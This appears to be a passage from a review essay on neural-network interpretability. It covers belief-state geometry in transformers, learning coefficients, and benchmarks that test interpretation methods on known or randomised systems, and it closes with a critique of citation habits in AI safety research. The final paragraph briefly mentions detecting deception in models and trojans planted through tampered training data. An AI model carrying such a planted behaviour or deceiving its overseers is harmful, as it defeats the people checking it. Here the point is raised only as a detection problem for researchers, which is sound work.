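The first 1 was either the fixed 1 or a random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, because a random digit is 1 only half the time, so there is a 2/3 chance that the random digit comes next. In general, if $\eta$ is the current belief and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of probabilities for emitting token $x$ while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

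$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. By the last row the observer is certain. The three certain beliefs are the causal states of this process.

The last two rows give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for the token after it. That later token is certain to be 0 in the last row and has a one in four chance of being 0 in the row above. A network trained only to predict the next token may still need to distinguish the two beliefs, because the difference affects its prediction one step later. This argument is rigorous for recurrent networks, but it was only a hypothesis for transformers because they can reread the text at every step.

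### Fractal beliefs in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9, and each state emits its own letter 85% of the time. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For instance, an observer who is certain of the second state and then sees an A should assign a probability of about 37% to the first state, 59% to the second and 3% to the third. Updating on a letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeated updates produce a fractal, a pattern that recurs at ever smaller scales.

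The researchers trained a transformer with four layers and 64 activations per position to predict the next letter. They calculated the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression, a type of linear probe, to find the plane in the last layer's activations that best matched those beliefs. In that plane the activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

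A regression on 64 numbers might produce a convincing shape by accident, so the researchers also fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The fractal still appeared. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between belief states matched distances between activations with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The full geometry was spread across the layers, with no single layer containing all of it. Another researcher had built by hand a transformer that solves this task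 perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task does not require the linear representation that training produced.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same Mess3 network uses these beliefs, which the earlier experiment had not done. Changing the activations along the directions found by ordinary regression hardly affected the output. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, read the beliefs less accurately and drew a distorted triangle, but its directions steered the network well, reducing the error after an intervention from 0.214 to 0.002. The network therefore does seem to use the beliefs, but regression can read them accurately from directions that hardly affect the output. The ordinary regression had put 92% of its weight on a direction in which the activations varied by about $10^{-18}$. Variation that small is probably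 rounding error, which would make this an extreme case, but they found a similar failure in Llama-2-7B, for directions that encode people's birth years. They call Haufe's neuroimaging paper on decoder weights the closest precedent.

### Several processes at once

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each token combined the outputs of five independent processes, giving 432 possible tokens. Each process has three latent dimensions, so a joint belief about all five needs $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need $5\times2=10$. The researchers derived both figures before examining the networks. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in their activations fell to about 10, compared with the 135 predicted for a joint belief.

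When the processes depended slightly on one another, so that separate beliefs about them lost some accuracy, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. Research on sparse autoencoders mostly assumes that features occupy their own directions in a network, and this result offers an explanation for why they do.

### Language models and natural text

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on prompts containing artificial sequences from 75 kinds of hidden Markov process. The models' predictions approached the best possible as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm explained them in every case. A small transformer trained on one process mostly used a short window of recent tokens. If older tokens matter little, a model using such a window can predict almost as well as one that tracks a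 full belief about the hidden state, so good predictions alone don't show that a model tracks beliefs.

Balcells and colleagues (2026) looked inside open language models and found that they do build belief geometry from such prompts and use it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, repeated the test on three Qwen models before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The beliefs remained about as readable, with $R^2$ changing by at most 0.05. In small transformers, they could also check what information the model used. After fine-tuning on example answers, information that was irrelevant to the new task but useful for predicting the next token was 98% as readable as before, but changing it affected the model's decisions only 15% as much as before. Fine-tuning can therefore disconnect information from a model's decisions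 without removing it.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows the correct beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might form a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. In five of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature on at least some of the text. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. One of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, also had the highest steering score, 0.419, but a random group scored 0.358. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

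Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to the text so that there was a known answer to test for. A language model wrote ordinary text while the researcher steered it along one of eight unrelated feature directions at each token. The active direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A new transformer trained on this text represented the correct belief about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The score was 0.41 for a transformer whose training text had jumped between the eight directions in any order, so most of the result required no knowledge of the ring. The average activations for the eight directions gave better evidence that the new transformer had learned the ring. Of the 2,520 possible ring orders, the true one fitted these averages best, whereas it did not stand out in the comparison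 models.

### The learning coefficient

Physicists often ask how many arrangements of a material's atoms have nearly the same energy. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, asks a similar question about networks: how many settings of the weights have nearly the same loss? As the permitted increase in loss, $\epsilon$, shrinks, the volume of acceptable settings near a trained network shrinks roughly as

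$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, measured from their trained values. If the loss rises as $u^2+v^2$, the acceptable settings fill a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If it rises as $(u+v)^2$, the weights can change by equal and opposite amounts without affecting the loss, so the acceptable settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ is ½. Each direction that the data firmly constrain typically adds ½ to $\lambda$, and a free direction adds nothing. The coefficient is therefore a better measure of a solution's complexity than the number of weights, and researchers have used it to mark stages of learning in small transformers.

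Researchers estimate the learning coefficient of a real network by sampling many slightly altered weights, favouring those with a low loss, and averaging the increase in loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that under standard settings the samples in Pythia-1B were not local. The sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues then kept the changes small and compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit that they had identified separately by intervention. Across 154 saved stages of training, changes in how steeply the loss rose around a component had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Steepness is also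 only one part of the learning coefficient, and researchers could measure it without singular learning theory.

### Susceptibilities

A magnetic susceptibility is how strongly a material magnetises in a weak field. Physicists can calculate it from the material's random fluctuations without applying a field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, did the equivalent for a network. The field is a small change in the training data, such as slightly more legal text, and the response is a change in one component, such as an attention head. They did not retrain the network. They randomly altered the head's weights many times and calculated

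$$\chi=-\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L)$$

where $\phi$ is the resulting rise in the overall loss and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data mixture minus the loss on the original one. They also calculated this for single tokens. If changes to a head that harm the model overall also make a closing bracket less likely, $\chi$ is negative, and the head probably helps to predict the bracket. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

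They calculated these values for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters, then looked for the main patterns across heads and tokens. The strongest pattern separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second had positive values for all five heads in the model's induction circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text, and negative values for the other 11. The same split appeared in all four training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But this pattern accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. The researchers recognised the circuit because earlier work had identified it, and in an unfamiliar model they might not have known that such a small pattern mattered.

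*Patterning* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which giving more or less weight to the training examples associated with this pattern made the induction circuit form earlier or later, as the theory predicts. If this works in large models, developers could use it to encourage or discourage particular mechanisms during training instead of searching for them afterwards.

### Learning mechanics

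Simon and colleagues argue that results from many groups are converging on a theory of training, which Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, useful limits such as infinite width, simple laws relating performance to scale, a growing understanding of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across systems. Like the physics of gases, the theory would predict overall quantities rather than the value of each weight.

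Proponents of learning mechanics compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They propose that interpretability researchers find and describe the structures inside networks, while theorists explain from first principles why training produces them. They argue that a theory could help with safety by identifying which quantities to measure, since governments can hardly regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

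Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. But most of the evidence for belief geometry and susceptibilities comes from small networks, so the proposed theory may not cover the systems that researchers have so far explained best using physics.

### From small systems to large ones

The main objection to both approaches is that they have worked mostly on small or artificial systems. The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues concede that a full belief about natural language would need more dimensions than a model has activations, so a model would have to compress it in some unknown way.

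One reply is that a hidden Markov process can generate any sequence of tokens if it is allowed infinitely many states, but this fact doesn't help researchers decide which beliefs to look for. The factoring result is a better reply because it suggests that a model could represent a complicated world in many small pieces, each simple enough to find. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* adds that real training text mixes many sources, and reports that a transformer trained on an artificial mixture formed the geometry the theory predicted. These results extend the theory to harder artificial data, but there is still little evidence from natural text.

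According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied methods from singular learning theory to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but without an independently identified mechanism to check the results against.

### How the theories reached AI safety research

AI researchers working on planning under uncertainty had long used belief states. The physicists contributed the geometry of the whole set of beliefs and an argument that a network trained on prediction should contain that geometry. Sarah Marzen and Paul Riechers, two of the 2024 paper's five authors, had earlier published with Crutchfield and already knew the theory's results and limits, which other researchers would have had to learn from an unfamiliar literature.

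AI safety organisations paid for much of the work. The blog post *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, which preceded the paper, lists a Lightspeed Grant, an affiliation with the research programme PIBBSS and Riechers's place in the training programme MATS. Simplex, Shai and Riechers's group, later supported Levinson's search. Baker and colleagues at the research group Timaeus thank the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy and Manifund.

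The theory's predictions probably did the most to persuade other researchers. As *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) points out, the fractal is not visible in the training sequences or in the process that generates them, so it would have been hard to arrive at by adjusting a theory to fit the activations. Funding and expertise made the experiment possible, but other researchers would have had much less reason to adopt a vaguer theory with the same support.

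## Testing interpretation methods on systems already understood

The fractal was persuasive because the theory had predicted it before anyone looked inside the network. Researchers can test an interpretation method in much the same way, by applying it to a system they already understand or to one that contains nothing to find. Ecologists did this in 2004, when they compared importance scores on simulated data. Neuroscientists, climate scientists and AI researchers have since run similar tests, and some popular methods did badly.

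### A dead salmon in a scanner

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a functional MRI scanner. According to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*, they showed it photographs of people and asked it to identify the emotions on their faces, a typical task for human volunteers. A common type of analysis found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of active voxels inside the fish's brain cavity.

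The error came from testing 8,064 voxels separately without correcting for the number of tests. The analysis counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce so strong a signal less than once in a thousand tries, so about eight voxels should pass by chance. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000006 per voxel. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections, no active voxels remained, even at relaxed thresholds.

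Many brain researchers were skipping this correction at the time. But a test on a dead fish can only reveal false alarms. To find out whether a method detects what is there, researchers need a system that does something they understand.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in almost identical form, in Atari's game console. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so a simulation could give the state of every transistor at every moment. Engineers also know what a good explanation of the chip looks like: the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with circuits such as adders and registers, which store numbers. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey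 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and studied them as neuroscientists would study the behaviours of an animal.

Jonas and Kording began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped every game, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and the rest had no effect. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, even if its lesion stops only that game. For example, a transistor might help to carry a digit when the chip adds two numbers, and Donkey Kong might be the only game that needs that carry before its first frame. The lesion would show that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but not what the transistor does.

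Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves, which plot how often a neuron fires against some property of a stimulus. They plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors switched on much more often at a particular brightness. None of the five in their published examples directly controls brightness, and the pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

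Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorization, a dimensionality reduction method that chemists apply to mixed spectra, to summarise the activity of all the transistors as six components. They compared these components with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These matches are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording also chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable result, and displayed the clearest of 150 possible matches. Neuroscientists who apply this method to a brain can't check which matches matter.

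One method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

The methods therefore revealed many facts about the chip, but nothing that would lead someone to the idea of an adder. Jonas and Kording gave no numerical scores, so their study doesn't rank the methods. They also tested only simple versions, such as lesioning single transistors but not combinations. They thought lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation instead of starting a whole game. AI researchers can do the equivalent by choosing narrow prompts.

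### Climate data with known attributions

Climate scientists wanted a score for each method. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points. The quantity to predict, which stood for a regional climate variable, was a sum of separate contributions:

$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458})$$

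Here $x_i$ is how far the temperature at point $i$ is from normal, and each $C_i$ is a bent line that passes through zero. The correct attribution for each point is $C_i(x_i)$. A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained about 99% of the variance in the rest. The researchers then correlated each method's attributions with the correct ones.

The plain gradient, the basis of the first saliency maps, had an average correlation of almost zero because it measures how the output would change with the input, not how much the input contributed. Suppose $C_i$ is $2x_i$ and the temperature $x_i$ is one degree below normal. The contribution is −2, but the gradient is +2, because warming would raise the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the correct contribution, −2. That method had an average correlation of about 0.8, as did integrated gradients, the basic rule of relevance propagation,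 and occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change in the output.

The score of 0.8 probably understates these methods. Occlusion would be exactly right if applied to the true function, because setting $x_i$ to zero removes $C_i(x_i)$ and nothing else. So its errors must come from the network, which had learned slightly different contributions. The network could have attributed part of one point's contribution to a neighbouring point, since their temperatures rise and fall together. Even a network that predicts almost perfectly can differ noticeably from the function that produced its training data, so this benchmark can't distinguish a very good method from a perfect one.

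The same team then tested networks that process images. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, trained one to judge whether circular or square frames covered more of a picture. If the answer is "circles", pixels in circles should have positive attributions and pixels in squares negative ones. The ranking changed:

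| Method | Sea temperatures (average correlation) | Circles and squares (typical correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Relevance propagation, mixed rules | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Mixed rules, with relevance spread evenly in the lowest layers | not tested | 0.7 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
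| PatternAttribution | not tested | 0.4 |
| Relevance propagation, positive contributions only | lower than the basic rule | 0.1–0.2 |

The last method did worst because it gives every frame the same sign. The mixed rules did best, but failed a further test. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same, a change like switching from kelvin to degrees Celsius. Pixels inside the frames now had a value of zero, and both the mixed rules and input × gradient gave them no attribution. Deep SHAP and the version that spreads relevance evenly were unaffected.

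The network for a real climate task, counting the bands of moist air called atmospheric rivers, was almost twice as deep, and most gradient methods produced maps too noisy to read. Nobody knew the correct attributions for that task, so without the benchmark a climate scientist would have had little basis for choosing between the maps.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Researchers can check whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned even when they do not know the correct explanation of a photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, to see how the maps changed. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.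 Olden and Jackson's 2002 randomization test used nearly the same procedure, but to compare importance scores with those expected by chance.

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced maps that barely changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. A doctor who used such maps to find out why a network had diagnosed a disease would see the outlines in the scan whether or not the network had learned anything about the disease.

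Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, so they do more than detect edges. With integrated gradients and input × gradient, the pattern of positive and negative values became unrelated to the original almost immediately, but a person could still see the shape of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The shape remains because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background is zero, so the map is blank outside the digit whatever the weights are.

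These results almost reverse the ranking from the sea temperature test, where the plain gradient scored near zero and input × gradient scored 0.8. The tests measure different things. Scrambling the weights shows whether a map depends on them, but a map can depend on them completely without showing how much each input contributed.

Later researchers questioned how much the scrambling test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) re-examined the test as a question about cause and effect. The test is hard to interpret when a picture contains a single object on a plain background, because a sensible map may highlight the object for both the trained and the scrambled network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling, and that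 the outcome depended on how the researchers chose the random weights.

### The dead salmon in AI interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea of scrambling to methods that AI safety researchers use. In its simplest experiment, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative with better than chance accuracy, using activations from a version of the language model BERT whose weights were all random.

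Unlike the activity in the original salmon, which was noise and disappeared after a correction for the number of tests, the information in the random network is real. Each word still gets its own list of numbers, and enough of this information survives the random layers for a probe to learn which lists belong to words like "awful". Comparing the probe with guessing is therefore the wrong way to test what BERT learned in training.

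The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The experiments used 100 random networks for each of three tasks:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. The advantage did grow in later layers, so a test with more than 1,000 sentences might detect it.
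- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better.
- For the coordinates of places, the researchers used Pythia-160M, kept its trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers with which the model starts) and randomised the rest. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than this, so they do add something, but much of the "map of the world" was present before the first layer.

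These results mean that a probe's accuracy greatly overstates what the other layers contribute, though those layers may still contain the information. The paper reports that other researchers have found apparently interpretable features in sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers, and plausible circuits in random networks.

Random networks can't solve a second problem, which the paper describes as more fundamental. Suppose two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are equally small, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. Researchers can rule out both by changing one unit at a time. If they force A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with only B would still output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit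 with only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, much as chemists report a range of spectra, along with the uncertainty and the kind of random network they used for comparison. Many of these checks take little compute, since researchers can shuffle labels or randomise one block of layers without retraining the model. The paper exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses for others to test.

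### Transformers with planted circuits

AI researchers can also build a transformer whose workings they already know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program, such as one that counts how often a letter has appeared so far, into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler assigns each step of the program to a particular part of the transformer, researchers can check whether a method for finding circuits picks out the right parts. Earlier attempts used image classifiers and could build in a known mechanism for only part of a model.

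*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs and their corresponding transformers. GPT-4-turbo, a long-outdated language model, wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, so people had to write the others.

Unlike ordinary transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and activations and no features in superposition, so a method could do well on them and fail on an ordinary model. *InterpBench* (2024) raises this problem and offers transformers that are trained to follow a known circuit and have weights and activations similar to those of ordinary ones. These make the test more realistic, but their circuits may be known with less certainty, since training may only approximate a circuit that a compiler would reproduce exactly.

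### Whether the results carry over

Jonas and Kording accept that a microprocessor differs from a brain. People designed the chip, while brains evolved. Neurons are noisy and have thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor, and brains have backups for many of their functions. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it. They therefore see little reason to trust a method on a brain if it fails on the chip.

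The reply is good but incomplete, because a method can rely on a property that the harder system has and the easier one lacks. Tuning curves, for example, may work better where many neurons contribute to the same function and each responds in a graded way. The climate benchmarks give the objection some support, since the basic rule of relevance propagation tied for first place on one artificial problem and was well behind on the next. Good scores are even harder to transfer than bad ones, because a language model has many interactions between inputs and the temperature function has none.

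The objection is much weaker against random networks. A scrambled BERT has the same layers, number of units and input text as the real one, and differs only in what it has learned. If a method finds as much in the scrambled network as in the trained one, its results don't show that training produced what it found. Random networks are therefore the most useful of these tests for large language models, though, like the salmon test, they can't show that a method finds everything that is there.

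### Five principles of inference

Hu and colleagues drew on the history of neuroscience to propose rules for moving from an experimental result to a claim about a mechanism. They start from the premise that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and cite the saliency checks as evidence. Their five principles then address different gaps in the argument:

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
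| Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis | In the prefrontal cortex, a decoder can still read task information after researchers exclude the neurons that individually respond to it |
| Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses | Decoders can read an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it |
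| Distinguish affecting a behaviour from having a particular role in it | Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a zebra finch's song at once, but after permanent damage the song recovers |
| Distinguish the roles of parts from how the parts depend on one another | When a mouse plans a movement, activity recovers after researchers silence one side of a motor region, but not after they silence both |
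| Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the original choice of what to study | Single sparse autoencoder features vary between training runs, but the regions they fill together are stable |

Labeling transistors as "Donkey Kong transistors" clearly violates the third principle. The finch example shows why the principle matters in brains too, because silencing the region also disturbs circuits that depend on it. Hu and colleagues suggest stating what operation a part performs, then predicting which other quantities an intervention should change and which it should not.

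They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether researchers who follow the principles make fewer mistakes. The principles also require more judgement than a comparison with random networks, which gives a number. But the principles cover errors that such a comparison would miss. For example, a real circuit in a trained model would easily outperform a random one, but a researcher could still misunderstand what it does.

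### Citations among the tests

The 2025 paper drew on the salmon study and cites both Bennett and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues, but it does not discuss the microprocessor. Hu and colleagues cite the saliency checks but neither of the neuroscience tests, although their subject is what AI researchers can learn from neuroscience. Mamalakis and colleagues also cite the saliency checks in their first benchmark, but not the ecologists' simulation, the salmon or the microprocessor. Adebayo and colleagues say a machine learning paper by Zhang and colleagues inspired them to shuffle labels.

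Neuroscientists did not always link their own tests to each other either. Jonas and Kording took their idea from a 2002 essay that asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and they do not cite the salmon study. Their question has since come up in cell biology, where *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, suggests that the field may be in a similar position, with a lot of data but few satisfying explanations of mechanism.

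## Citation between the fields and what its absence has cost

Researchers who tested interpretation methods credited some of the earlier tests and overlooked others. The record for the methods themselves is just as uneven:

| Earlier work | Later counterpart in AI research | Years between | Earlier work cited? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists' index of input importance (1991) | Saliency maps (2013) | 22 | No | Reinvented, in computer vision |
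| Chemists' analysis of ambiguous mixtures (1971) | Studies of unstable autoencoder features (2026) | 55 | No, in two papers | Unused |
| Sparse coding in neuroscience (1996) | Sparse autoencoders for language models (2023) | 27 | Yes | Borrowed |
| Shapley values from multiple lesions (2004) | Neuron Shapley (2020) | 16 | No | Reinvented, in machine learning |
| Brain decoding (2003) | Probes of networks (2016) | 13 | Not established | Undecided |
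| Representational similarity analysis (2008) | Centred kernel alignment, CKA (2019) | 11 | Yes | Borrowed, in machine learning |
| Search for fixed points and saddles (2012) | Analysis of looped language models (2026) | 14 | No in one paper, yes in another | Largely unused |
| Network motifs and other graph statistics (2002) | Proposal to apply graph statistics to transformers (2026) | 24 | Yes, as a field | Largely unused |
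| Symbolic regression on trained networks (2020) | Transformers turned into programs (2026) | 6 | Yes | Borrowed, mostly for program synthesis |
| Computational mechanics (1989) | Belief states in transformers (2024) | 35 | Yes | Borrowed |
| Dead salmon in a scanner (2009) | Comparison with random networks (2025) | 16 | Yes | Borrowed |

Each row rests on a few selected papers, so the share of "yes" entries is not an estimate of how often AI researchers cite the work they build on. The table also can't include links that nobody has noticed.

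Both clear reinventions happened in the wider field of machine learning. In AI safety research, older methods more often go unused than get reinvented. The number of years between the older and newer work doesn't measure delay. Researchers who cited the older work did so 6 to 35 years later, and those who reinvented it took 16 and 22 years, which falls within the same range. Also, nobody could have applied computational mechanics to a transformer before 2017, when Google introduced the design.

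### Citations to other fields

The most detailed counts cover natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, not interpretability. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 NLP papers. Computer science received 81.8% of them, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. In 1990, computer science received about 54%. Neither physics nor chemistry was among the four outside fields that NLP cites most.

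They also calculated a diversity index,

$$1-\sum_f p_f^2$$

where $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field $f$. It is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. The shares above give about 0.32. The index was 0.58 in 1980 and fell to 0.31 in 2022, while most other fields did not become less diverse. Some concentration is natural, because most NLP papers are themselves computer science and every field cites itself heavily. But even computer science as a whole exceeds the average field's share of citations to computer science by only 32.6 percentage points, and NLP exceeds it by 73.9.

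*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found a similar change over a longer period. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. The paper also found that AI came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

A citation to another field can be superficial. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026) collects 2,031 papers that combine NLP with social science and classifies 950 citations by purpose. Of the 413 citations to other disciplines, 39% merely pointed to related work, and 11% supplied an idea or method that the citing paper built on, compared with 8% of citations within the discipline. But 21% of citations within the discipline supplied a tool or method that the citing paper used directly, compared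 with 13% of citations to other disciplines, which more often supported a claim. If that pattern holds for interpretability, AI researchers who cite chemists or neuroscientists will not necessarily use their methods.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, made a much smaller check of a reading list for a workshop on explaining AI decisions. Of 17 relevant papers, four cited social science research on explanation, and only one built a model on it. They call the survey illustrative, and warn that AI papers sometimes cite two theories of explanation, from 1948 and 1967, that social scientists no longer accept.

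Neuroscientists who work with AI might carry methods between the fields, but *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) suggests that they are not typical neuroscientists. They regularly cite a mix of computer science, physics, statistics and engineering that the core of neuroscience does not. AI researchers who meet them may therefore learn little about the rest of the field.

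### Citations to older work

Most of the earlier papers in the table were over a decade old when their counterparts appeared, so AI researchers could have missed them by reading only recent work. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas et al., 2024) compared citations across 20 fields and three branches of computer science. Citations to work more than ten years old had fallen from their peak by 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning, compared with an average of 2.2% across the 20 fields. Adjusted for the growing number of papers, the NLP decline was still 10.4%. Wahle and colleagues warn that too much forgetting leads to unnecessary reinvention.

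In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) see less cause for concern. In their sample of about 300,000 preprints, the average age of a citation in machine learning fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 7.6 in 2022. It rose from 14.9 to 17.2 in one branch of mathematics and hardly changed in computer science outside AI. They attribute the drop to how quickly new results in AI make old ones obsolete.

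That explanation is reasonable for benchmark records, which matter little once beaten, but less so for mathematics. Kruskal's 1977 theorem on three-way tables is still true, and a warning about misleading decoder weights still applies to larger networks.

Neither study can settle whether AI researchers neglect work they ought to cite. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) defines citational amnesia as the tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past, and notes that nobody can measure it directly because experts have to judge what is enough, relevant and good. The timing of the reinventions also only partly fits the trend. Simonyan and colleagues overlooked the chemists in 2013, before the decline in machine learning began, though Neuron Shapley appeared during the decline, in 2020.

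### Casper's critique

Casper's 2023 critique, which included the dispute over entanglement, concerned the AI safety community's isolation from other research on the inner workings of neural networks. A survey he co-wrote the year before divided this research into 21 subsections. One was about circuits, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four. Some subsections cover many more papers than others, so the count is a rough measure, but someone who read only safety research would probably miss most of the subject. Casper had also often heard people in the safety community advise junior researchers to start on projects instead of reading much of the literature.

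His examples mostly come from machine learning and other parts of computer science, and his argument hardly involves physics or chemistry. Working out by hand which algorithm a network has learned resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and textbooks on program synthesis already explain why it is hard to do on a large scale. He saw a 2022 method for reading truth from a model's activations without labelled examples as a form of probing, and complained that the paper that introduced it did not engage with earlier research on probes. He also thought detecting deception was almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has planted in a model by tampering with its training data.

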